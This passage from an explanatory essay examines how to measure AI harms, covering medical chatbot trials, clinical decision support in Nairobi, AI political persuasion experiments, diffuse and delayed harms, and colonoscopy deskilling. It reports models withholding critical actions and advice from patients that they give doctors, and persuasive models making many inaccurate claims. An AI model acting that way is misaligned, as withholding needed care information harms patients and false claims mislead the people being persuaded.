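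Wu and colleagues also recruited 101 American generalist physicians and gave each of them six cases. Every physician did two cases with conventional resources such as internet searches, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked, in varying order. The researchers scored their plans by combining two proportions:

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a physician's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that the physician included. Severe errors count 24 times as much as mild ones. A plan with 90 percent precision and 50 percent recall would score 0.64.

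Physicians scored higher with access to AI than without it, but still lower than many AI systems working alone. Those who used the chatbot sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. Plans that combined all of its suggestions with the physicians' own would have scored higher than either the physicians' actual plans or the chatbot's suggestions alone.

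This is good evidence that AI can help generalists with difficult questions, but weaker evidence that the AI systems are safer than the doctors. Writing everything down raises the score, and busy physicians may leave out steps they would routinely take, even though the instructions asked for completeness. Wu and colleagues also compare doctors and AI on this combined score, not on the share of cases with potential for severe harm, so there is no human figure to compare with the 2.9 and 24.6 percent.

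AI help can also introduce new mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, AI raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, which cut their errors by about 40 percent. When the AI gave a supporting citation, the share of physicians who accepted its correct advice after being wrong rose from 34 to 77 percent. But the share who resisted its wrong advice after being right fell from 92 to 35 percent.

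Whether citations help overall depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the doctor. If it is right in a share p of disagreements and the doctor is right in the rest, the doctor's final answer is correct

- without a citation: 0.34p + 0.92(1 − p)
- with a citation: 0.77p + 0.35(1 − p)

The two are equal when p is 0.57. Citations would therefore improve decisions with an AI that is right in 80 percent of its disagreements and worsen them with one that is right in half. A trial with one model cannot establish how safe the same arrangement would be with another.

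### When the patient asks

AI models' answers also depend on who is asking. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested models on clinical scenarios written as though a doctor or a patient were asking. The models shared more with the doctor. One would give a doctor, but not a patient, a schedule for gradually coming off benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. When the models' safety training conflicted with what the patient needed, they included critical actions about 13 percentage points less often for laypeople than for doctors. A low rate of harmful omissions in answers to doctors may therefore not hold for answers to patients.

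Researchers at the University of Oxford tested the public directly, in a trial that Nature Medicine published in February 2026. They recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave them everyday medical scenarios that doctors had written, such as a sudden severe headache after a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and whether to treat it at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. The researchers assigned them at random to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever methods they would normally use, such as an internet search. The figures below come from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*:

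| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | 34.5% at most | about 43% |
| People using their usual methods | 47% | about 43% |

People who used a chatbot for medical advice were no better than people using other methods at deciding what to do, and they were worse at working out what was wrong. Reuters' *AI no better than other methods for patients seeking medical advice* (2026) led with the first result, but the second is more surprising because the models identified the problem nearly every time when researchers gave them the full case.

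In the chat logs, participants often left out important details, and the models named a relevant condition in only 65 to 73 percent of conversations. Even if every correct answer came from the chatbot, only about half of the participants who received a correct suggestion picked it out. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, replies often mixed good and bad advice, and small changes in wording could produce very different answers.

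*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes two participants with the same life-threatening scenario. One typed "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot told them to go to the emergency room. The other described it less dramatically, and the chatbot recommended aspirin and staying home.

Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise that describing the models as doing better "alone" is somewhat misleading, because people experienced with language models probably wrote their prompts. This is a fair criticism of the 94.9 percent figure, but it does not affect the comparison between the randomly assigned groups. OpenAI objected that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and said it had since addressed some of the concerns. This objection is stronger, because a newer model might ask about details a user forgets to mention.

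Newer products still make serious triage errors, at least on written cases. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, underestimated the urgency of 51.6 percent of emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8 percent of cases suitable for home care. One of the researchers, Girish Nadkarni, told Riddle that the chatbot recognised textbook emergencies but struggled to judge how long a patient could wait. OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people use ChatGPT. To find out whether the service is more dangerous than a telephone nurse or a worried parent, researchers would have to test nurses and parents on the same cases.

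### Patients in Nairobi

None of the participants in the Oxford trial was ill, so it couldn't measure effects on patients' health. Some of the best evidence on real patients comes from Penda Health's clinics. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the officers' notes during a visit. A green light means it has found no problem, a yellow one comes with advice, and a red one requires the officer to read a warning before continuing.

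Korom and colleagues, who work for Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Clinicians with the tool made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. At follow-up, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. That difference was not statistically significant.

The reviewers judged visits from the clinicians' notes, so the reduction in errors might partly reflect better notes. Physician reviewers found 13 percent fewer treatment errors, but when Korom and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the reviewer, the reduction was 22 percent. An AI reviewer may give higher ratings to the kind of notes that another AI model prompts clinicians to write.

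Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a randomised trial in 16 of Penda's clinics. They assigned 103 clinical officers at random to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025, and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, as judged by experts:

| | With AI Consult | Without |
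|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The unadjusted failure rate was about 8 percent higher with AI. But after adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, with a 95 percent interval from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Failures were uncommon enough that odds and rates are nearly the same.

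The estimate probably changed direction because the patients were unevenly spread. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and those without saw 401, while at another they saw 90 and 585. If the first clinic has sicker patients, the AI group will have more failures even if the tool helps. Randomising 103 clinicians makes this kind of imbalance more likely than randomising 9,347 patients would. The adjusted figure is better, but it is compatible with a useful benefit, no effect or a slight harm.

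The tool improved the work that experts could inspect. Officers who used it were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, and their patients spent slightly less on antibiotics. The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 4 percent of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Penda had found no unsafe advice in an earlier audit of 100 cases from the tool's first version. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a rate of up to 3 percent, and red alerts are probably harder cases.

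If notes improve but outcomes don't clearly change, the errors may have seldom mattered, or the outcomes may have come too late to count. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinical officer who credits AI Consult with making her check a baby's heart. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent the baby home, the defect might well have gone unnoticed for more than 14 days, and the trial would have recorded no failure. A short trial could therefore miss a benefit like this one, though a single story can't show how often that happens.

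### Compared with no care at all

Unlike Penda's patients, who had a clinician whether or not AI was used, many people who consult a chatbot have none. Some doctors argue that the fair comparison is with the care those people would otherwise get. Wu and colleagues ask "compared with what?" and point out that failing to act can itself cause harm. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that chatbot advice is much better than nothing and better than "what you would get from your second cousin."

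*We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied* makes the argument using British figures. About one person in seven turns to a chatbot instead of a family doctor, and a quarter of those do so because of waiting times. The essay objects that critics compare chatbots with an unhurried appointment that these people can't get. It also argues that if the possibility of error disqualifies AI, the same standard should disqualify the existing health system.

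The argument is right that a chatbot can be worse than a doctor and still do good. But the baseline depends on what each user would otherwise have done, and for someone who would have gone to a doctor, the doctor is the right comparison. The same essay reports that one in five people who used AI for health advice decided against seeing a professional because of what the chatbot told them. In a survey that *CARE-Bench* cites, 41 percent of Americans who used AI for health information said a major reason was to decide whether to see a provider.

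Suppose that a certain illness leads to serious harm in 10 percent of people who get no care, 3 percent of those who rely on a chatbot and 1 percent of those who see a doctor. If 1,000 people use the chatbot, and 250 of them would otherwise have had no care:

| Group | Harmed without the chatbot | Harmed with the chatbot | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 with no other care | 25 | 7.5 | 0.3 |
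| 750 who would have seen a doctor | 7.5 | 22.5 | 3.0 |
| All 1,000 | 32.5 | 30 | 0.92 |

Overall, the chatbot prevents a little harm, but it triples the risk for three-quarters of its users. If fewer than about 22 percent of users had no other care, it would cause more harm than it prevents.

The status quo argument therefore supports offering chatbots to people who can't reach a doctor, but it gives little reason to stop worrying about everyone else. It also depends on knowing what people do without AI. The control group in the Oxford trial searched the internet and used their own judgement, and they did at least as well as the people with chatbots. Another trial of the same design could test fairly cheaply whether people using current models would do better.

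### Defects in code

In software, a comparison can easily lose its main advantage. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, compared 470 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) in its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* (2025). It found an average of 10.83 issues in those that people had written with AI and 6.45 in those that people seemed to have written alone, a rate ratio of about 1.7.

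The comparison does not control for task difficulty, because the two groups of pull requests made different changes to different projects. If the ones written with AI were also 1.7 times as long, the number of issues per line would be the same. Programmers might also use AI mostly for routine work, and then a fair comparison would make AI look worse. And an issue a reviewer raises may never cause a failure, just as an error in a clinician's notes may never hurt a patient.

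In a better test, researchers would take a list of real programming tasks, randomly choose which ones programmers may use AI for, and hide from reviewers how each piece of code was written. They would then count the faults that appeared when the code was used. This would cost far more than analysing public code, partly because the researchers would have to wait for faults to appear.

### Beyond the cases in the trial

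Controlled comparisons are usually too small to detect rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients, over ten times as many as they had. They found no serious event that the tool had caused among the 4,693 patients in the AI group. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,560. At that rate, Penda's clinics, which handle more than 1,000 visits a day, could have over 200 such events a year.

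Written cases are cheaper, but adding variants of the same case helps less than it seems to. In NOHARM, a system's results on the 11 versions of a case were strongly correlated, at between 0.5 and 0.85. The usual correction is

effective number of cases = total cases ÷ (1 + (versions per case − 1) × correlation)

This makes 1,100 cases equivalent to between 116 and 183 independent ones. A system that made no severe errors on them could still make severe errors in about 2 percent of similar cases.

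People also change their behaviour once a tool becomes common. In a trial, the researchers decide which cases the AI sees. Outside it, people may bring more problems to a chatbot, or stop bringing them to a doctor, so total harm can rise even if each task becomes safer. If AI cut the defects in each software change by a third but programmers made three times as many changes, total defects would double. Noticing that would require a count of the changes, which is the exposure figure this method was supposed to make unnecessary. Clinicians may adapt too. During Korom and colleagues' study, the share of visits in the AI group that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent, probably because clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes. Over several years they might instead come to rely on the alerts and lose some of their skill.

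Some of an AI tool's effects reach people who don't use it. Officers in the Nairobi trial shared clinics, so those without AI may have picked up good habits from colleagues who had it, which would make the tool look less useful than it was. Harm can also reach non-users. If a chatbot is overcautious and sends someone with a mild fever to the emergency department, that patient will probably go home unharmed. But if 20 such people arrive in one evening, someone with chest pain may wait longer for a doctor, and a trial that follows only the chatbot's users would not count that patient.

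## The view that per-use rates miss diffuse and informational harms

A patient kept waiting in a crowded emergency department suffers a definite harm, which hospital records could reveal. Sceptics argue that even complete records would miss other harms, because these have no clear event to count and no unaffected people to compare with.

### A changed mind leaves no police report

A crash happens at a known time and place, and the police report usually names the people it hurt. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a new vaccine. It tells her, truthfully, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting the injection, and she decides to wait.

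It isn't clear that a countable event has happened. In 2021 the Chicago Tribune published a similar story, and experts still disagree about whether it was misinformation. According to the Pulitzer Center, a journalism organisation, the American Psychological Association treats it as a prime example of misinformation because the headline raised concern. But the story was factual, and it explained that the authorities had not established a link with the vaccine. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist, doesn't think it useful to call it misinformation. Two reviewers who had read the chatbot's full answer could disagree in the same way.

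The victim is hard to identify too. The woman may stay healthy, or she may infect her father, who has never used a chatbot. Like the Claude users who rated such conversations favourably, she is unlikely to complain, because she doesn't believe anyone misled her.

Nobody can observe what she would have done without the chatbot, so its effect on her is uncertain. A friend might have told her the same story the next day. A trial with thousands of people could estimate how many delayed their vaccination because of such an answer, but it could not identify them.

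Severity is the hardest to settle. A police officer can record whether an injury is incapacitating, but there is no similar scale for a drop in a person's confidence from 70 to 60 out of 100. Whether the drop is a harm at all depends on whether 70 was justified and on what the person does next.

Researchers who study smoking already deal with unidentifiable victims and uncertain causes, so these problems alone don't rule out a rate. More data can't settle what should count as a harm, but researchers can publish a definition and count by it, so that even people who reject the definition can check the count.

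### Harm to people the system never touched

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) gives a deeper reason why some harms don't fit a rate. Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm, using the example of a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. A person it discriminates against suffers individual harm, and collective harm is the sum of such harms across the affected group. Societal harm is damage to an interest that all citizens share, in this case living in a society that treats people equally, so it also affects people whose faces the system never scans.

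Individual and collective harm can be expressed as a rate, for example by dividing the number of wrongful matches by the number of searches. Societal harm, as Smuha defines it, is more than the sum of harms to individuals, so adding up those harms would not capture it. It also tends to come from widespread and repeated use, whereas when we calculate a rate per use, we assume that harm grows roughly in proportion to use.

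That assumption can fail badly in an election. Suppose a candidate is ahead by 10,000 votes, and chatbots persuade some of her supporters to stay at home. She still wins if 9,000 stay at home, but loses if 11,000 do. That 22 percent increase in the number of people persuaded changes who governs the country. Dividing the effect by the number of conversations would therefore be of little use in predicting the effect on the next election.

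Smuha also explains why few people complain about such harms. They often don't know that an AI system was involved, or can't prove it, which she calls the knowledge gap problem. Even when they do know, the harm to each person may be too small to be worth challenging, which she calls the threshold problem. She is writing about lawsuits, but the same obstacles would keep cases out of an incident database.

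Damage to equality or democracy can partly be measured by counting the people it eventually affects, and one could argue that it matters only because of those effects. If citizens lose trust in the police, for example, some will stop reporting burglaries, and researchers could measure that with a survey. But the result would apply to the whole city, and nobody could sensibly assign a share of the lost trust to each facial recognition search.

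### When non-users are affected too

Dividing one rate by another requires a comparison group that the AI system has not affected. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* why such a group can be hard to find. They borrow a distinction from air pollution research between personal exposure, which is a person's own use of AI, and ambient exposure, which comes from the AI in the institutions and information around them. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT may still have an AI system judge their insurance claim or decide how long they wait in an emergency department.

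Let b be the risk of some harm in a world without AI, s the extra risk that AI adds for everybody, and u the further risk for people who use it themselves. A study that compares users with non-users gives

observed ratio = (b + s + u) ÷ (b + s)

but the full effect on users is

true ratio = (b + s + u) ÷ b

If b is 2 percent, s is 2 percent and u is 0.2 percent, the observed ratio is 4.2 ÷ 4 = 1.05 and the true ratio is 4.2 ÷ 2 = 2.1. AI has more than doubled the risk, but users look only 5 percent worse off than non-users. Better data on both groups would make the 1.05 more precise but no closer to 2.1. A human baseline has the same weakness if the humans are also influenced by AI, since a friend who gives bad medical advice may be repeating what a chatbot told them.

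Effects on non-users can also make AI's effect look larger than it is. Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs, and 50 of them use AI to write their cover letters. Without AI, each half would have got five jobs. With it, the users get seven and the non-users get three. The users' success rate is 14 percent, compared with 6 percent for the non-users, so AI seems to more than double an applicant's chances. But the users' two extra jobs came from the non-users. If all 100 applicants used AI, their average chance would be 10 percent, the same as if none of them did.

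Randomised trials can also miss diffuse harms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people in a control group may use AI without permission, and that effects can spread within teams or classes. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) likewise points out that a person with a chronological feed will still see what an algorithm chose, because friends share posts that their own feeds recommended.

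Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, applies this point to the debate over social media and teenagers' mental health. In typical trials, people quit social media for one to three weeks while nearly everyone they know stays on it. Skeptics of the harms describe the benefits of quitting as small. Felton replies that the case against social media concerns what happened when a whole generation joined. A teenager without an account may still be lonely because her friends now make their plans online. Small effects in these trials are therefore weak evidence that social media is safe. They aren't evidence of a large hidden harm either, and Felton doesn't claim they are.

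### A thousand admissions that nobody reports

A harm that adds up person by person can still be spread too thinly for anyone to notice. Suppose 100 million people ask a chatbot about their health, and its slightly overconfident answers raise each person's risk of a hospital admission that year by 1 in 100,000. The chatbot would cause 1,000 extra admissions. Suppose also that 20 people end up in hospital that year after following plainly dangerous advice, and newspapers report all 20 cases.

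Suppose a chatbot's dangerous advice puts 20 users in hospital, and its slightly overconfident answers put another 1,000 there. The second harm is 50 times as large, but an incident database would contain only the 20. If a million users would have gone into hospital anyway, no doctor could pick out the extra thousand among the million. Reading the conversations wouldn't help much, because each answer is only a little too confident. If the company eliminated the dangerous advice, the database would show no new cases, although total harm would have fallen by only about 2 percent.

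Something similar seems to have happened with vaccine posts on Facebook, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. Researchers asked survey participants how headlines from 130 vaccine stories affected their intention to get vaccinated. They used the answers to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated in early 2021, then weighted each link by its number of views:

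| Links | Effect on vaccination intention, per US Facebook user |
|---|---|
| Fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation | 0.05 points lower |
| Sceptical of vaccines but not flagged | 2.28 points lower |

A flagged link did more damage per view than an unflagged one, but flagged links received only 0.3 percent of the views. The Tribune story alone had more than six times as many views as all the flagged links combined. Across 233 million users, a drop of 2.28 points is equivalent to about 5.3 million people deciding not to get vaccinated. That figure is based on predicted intentions, and people may react differently to a headline in a survey than in a feed. Still, the researchers estimated a harm that no list of incidents would contain, so a harm can be measurable even if nobody reports it.

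### Changing minds in nine minutes

Researchers can measure quite precisely how much a chatbot changes opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which AI models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Their ratings moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the model's side than those of people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained after a month.

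The models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information, some of it wrong. About 16 percent of their claims were inaccurate under average conditions, and about 30 percent under the most persuasive conditions. The false claims didn't seem to explain the persuasion, though, because telling one model to make up facts did not make it significantly more persuasive.

An experiment the following year added a human baseline. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of people who argued by text for the same positions:

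| Persuaders | Average shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI moved people nearly 13 points, about 2.7 times as far as the online workers did and 1.6 times as far as the debaters. Much of its advantage came from speed. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it only tied with debaters they had coached. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12, so the unrestricted AI was more persuasive per conversation but less persuasive per claim.

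The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

None of these numbers measures harm. A person's opinion may move 10 points because they learned that a policy is working or because they believed a false statistic. In one of the 2026 experiments, AI persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional canvassers did, and few people would consider that a harm. Accuracy would help separate good persuasion from bad, but participants judged it poorly. Their sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate.

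Changes in opinion also predict behaviour poorly. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures (the correlations were 0.05 and 0.18, neither significant). Packing a conversation with facts worked well on opinions but produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies tested. A regulator who used opinion change to estimate effects on behaviour could therefore rank the systems wrongly.

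Elections are closer to the harm people fear. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. American participants became 2.1 points more likely to say they would vote for Kamala Harris after talking with a chatbot that supported her, and 1.4 points more likely to say they would vote for Donald Trump after talking with one that supported him. The effects in Canada were larger, at 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre when the chatbot could use facts. The experiments measured stated intentions, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

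These experiments are good evidence that AI can persuade people, but much weaker evidence of how far it has changed public opinion, mainly because they don't show how many people have such conversations. All the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and few voters may want to spend nine minutes debating housing policy with an AI. If 1 percent of a population had a conversation that moved them 12.9 points, the average opinion would move by 0.13 points at first, and by only about 0.02 once the effect among those people had faded to 1.9.

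### How much misinformation was there before?

The right human baseline for persuasion depends on what the AI replaces. A charity that would otherwise have hired canvassers should compare AI with canvassers. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) uses 30- to 60-second videos of human advocates as its baseline. That suits a campaign choosing between chatbots and advertisements, but a nine-minute chatbot conversation could be more persuasive than a video overall and still be less persuasive per minute.

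For misinformation as a whole, the natural baseline is how much people saw before generative AI. Nobody knows this well. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, collect estimates that use different denominators:

| Denominator | Share from untrustworthy sources |
|---|---|
| Political links Americans saw on Twitter, 2016 campaign | 6.7% |
| Americans' visits to news sites, around the 2016 election | 5.9% |
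| Web traffic in four countries, 2017–2021 | 0.1–4.4% |
| Americans' whole media diet, including television | 0.1% |

The highest figure is 67 times the lowest. Budak and colleagues conclude that exposure is generally low and that a small minority accounts for most of it. The estimates label whole websites instead of checking individual claims, so they count true stories on untrustworthy sites as misinformation and miss misleading stories in respectable newspapers. The Tribune story would count as reliable news. Other researchers consider online misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people realise, and Scientific American describes a vigorous academic debate about the size of the problem.

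Better measurements of online misinformation came too late to provide a baseline from before ChatGPT. Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025), which describes itself as the first large-scale, scientifically sound measurement across platforms, appeared almost three years after ChatGPT. The fact-checking group and its partners sampled posts on topics such as health and the war in Ukraine, giving more weight to posts that more people saw. They repeated the measurement in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia in October 2025. *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* puts the share of misleading or false posts at 25 percent on TikTok, 15 percent on Facebook and 1 percent on LinkedIn.

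About 24 percent of the misleading TikTok posts contained AI-generated images or video, and these posts made up roughly 6 percent of the sample. Misleading posts without such content made up another 19 percent, but we can't treat that as the level of misinformation there would have been without AI. Some people who posted an AI-generated fake doctor would otherwise have posted nothing, but others would have posted a misleading video of themselves, in which case AI changed the form of the misinformation without adding to it.

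### Borrowing from pollution research

Air pollution researchers rarely have an unexposed group either, since everybody breathes. They compare people who breathe more of a pollutant with people who breathe less, and estimate how much illness rises with the dose. They can then multiply that by the population's exposure:

total harm = number of people × average dose × harm per unit of dose

This simple version assumes that each extra unit does the same damage. It doesn't require identifying any victims, and the Facebook vaccine estimate works in much the same way.

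Researchers have tried parts of this method for AI. The 2025 experiments give a rough dose-response estimate, in which each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. But these experiments measured only the effect of one conversation on people's opinions. Parikh and colleagues compare such studies to learning about diet from a single meal in a laboratory. They propose following people for longer, for example by tracking teenagers' chatbot use for 12 months and recording who develops depression. However, depressed teenagers might seek out chatbots, and the chatbots would change during the study.

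Population surveys can measure exposure to AI. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on company data to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. In the survey they use, of 1,163 American adults, 57 percent used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among those without a high school diploma, 73 percent rarely or never used AI, compared with 41 percent of graduates. Because education is closely linked to health, any study of AI and health would have to separate the effects of the two. The survey does not estimate harm.

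Science Feedback's repeated sampling does more to measure ambient exposure, because it covers what people see whether or not they use AI themselves. It is also a much closer measure of exposure than GitHub stars are for deepfakes. Researchers now have two measurements from the same method, so they can follow the trend, though they can't reconstruct the level in 2021.

Staggered rollouts could help provide the missing comparison group. If a government introduced a chatbot in some towns' schools a year before others, researchers could compare whole towns, including the pupils who never used it. Felton recommends cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole groups at random, to study generative AI and misinformation.

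Such trials need a great many people. Suppose 40 schools with 500 pupils each take part, and pupils in the same school are slightly alike, with a correlation of 0.05. The correction for similar cases gives

20,000 ÷ (1 + 499 × 0.05) ≈ 771

so 20,000 pupils provide about as much information as 771 independent ones. Adding schools would help far more than adding pupils to each school.

Rollout studies also work only if some places get the technology later than others. Parikh and colleagues note that one model update can change what millions of people encounter, wherever they live, which leaves no later group for comparison. They suggest studying what happens when a platform changes its safety filters or a government passes a new rule. This is still a proposal, and their paper does not estimate the harm from such a change.

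Smuha also looks to environmental policy and proposes a public agency, modelled on the European Environment Agency, to monitor AI's effects on society. She concedes that damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but points out that existing indices break the rule of law into more concrete parts. For instance, an agency could track how often people successfully appeal against decisions officials made with AI. If successful appeals became rarer, officials might be making fewer mistakes, or people might be finding the decisions harder to challenge. To tell which, the agency would have to check a sample of the decisions, including those nobody appealed.

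## The view that average rates mislead when harms are delayed or correlated

Even with records of every harm and use, a per-use rate can mislead someone deciding whether to rely on an AI system. This year's harms may come from uses several years ago. Harms may also occur in large batches, but so rarely that a long record contains none.

### Harms that arrive after the count

Suppose an AI system causes one harm per 10,000 uses, and each harm appears five years after the use that caused it. People use the system a million times in its first year, and that number doubles every year after.

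| Year | Uses that year | Harms that appear | Harms ÷ uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 16 million | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 32 million | 100 | 1 in 320,000 |
| 7 | 64 million | 200 | 1 in 320,000 |

The 100 harms in year six come from the first year's million uses, so dividing them by 32 million understates the rate 32-fold. Waiting longer doesn't help, because harms and uses keep doubling together. In general,

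apparent rate = true rate ÷ (yearly growth factor)^(delay in years)

which here is the true rate divided by 2^5. If use were steady, the growth factor would be 1 and the error would disappear after the first five years.

The data from those first five years are the most misleading. The system has 31 million uses and no harms, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on the harm rate of about 1 in 10 million, but the true rate is a thousand times higher than that bound.

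Delay also biases comparisons with people. If human workers caused the same delayed harm as often as the machine, but did the same amount of work each year, their measured rate would be correct. The measured ratio of the machine's rate to theirs would then be 1 ÷ 32, or about 0.03, when the true ratio is 1.

Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of the number of American chatbot users rose about sevenfold between January 2024 and December 2025. If each person's use stayed the same, a harm that takes 23 months to appear would have looked about seven times rarer than it was, because harms caused by use in January 2024 would have been divided by use in December 2025.

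The remedy is to divide harms by the uses that caused them, as the study of British doctors did by following smokers for years. But this requires companies to keep usage records for that long. The answer may also come too late to be useful, because a chatbot's developer will probably have replaced the model several times before researchers have a good five-year rate for it.

### What doctors find with the AI switched off

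Some harm appears only when the tool is not in use. A doctor who gets used to software pointing out growths in the bowel may become worse at finding them unaided. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They used it on some days and not on others, so the same doctors continued to work both with and without it.

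The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer:

| Colonoscopies | Number | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the clinics had it | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after the clinics had it | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points within months, with a 95 percent interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

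A randomised trial that began after the AI arrived would have compared only the last two rows, and AI would have seemed to raise detection by 13 percent. Yet doctors with AI found adenomas slightly less often than they had before the clinics introduced it, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The trial's rate ratio would have been correct for its period, but AI would already have changed the human baseline. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI for this reason.

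The study has a serious weakness because it compares two periods instead of assigning clinics to AI at random. In comments republished by Science Media Centre Spain, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that doctors may have missed more because they were busier. The number rose mainly because a pause in Poland's national screening programme let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel. Detection also fell most at the clinics where it started highest, which might happen if their starting rates were unusually high by chance.

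It is also unclear how much harm followed. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy.

Later studies are more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 percent of examinations before they had AI, 31.5 percent while they used it and 30.0 percent after the researchers took it away. When the researchers allowed only for differences between doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp were 5 percent lower after AI than before it, with an interval from 18 percent lower to 11 percent higher. The same kind of calculation in the Polish study gave a 30 percent reduction in the odds, well outside that range.

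The two results may both be right, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may wear off once doctors stop using AI. A Japanese team followed doctors for three years and also found no decline in their performance without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, notes that the team included developers of the AI system, and Pedersen and colleagues add that three years of practice could have hidden a loss. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is therefore weak, and the evidence for a temporary loss comes from one study that its own authors call "hypothesis-generating."

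They used that phrase in reply to letters about their work. In one of those letters, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) advise hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular practice without it. Separate tracking is sensible because a combined average would hide a drop in detection without AI. If the software failed on one day in 50, and detection on those days was 22.4 percent instead of 28.4 percent, the yearly average would fall by only 0.12 percentage points.

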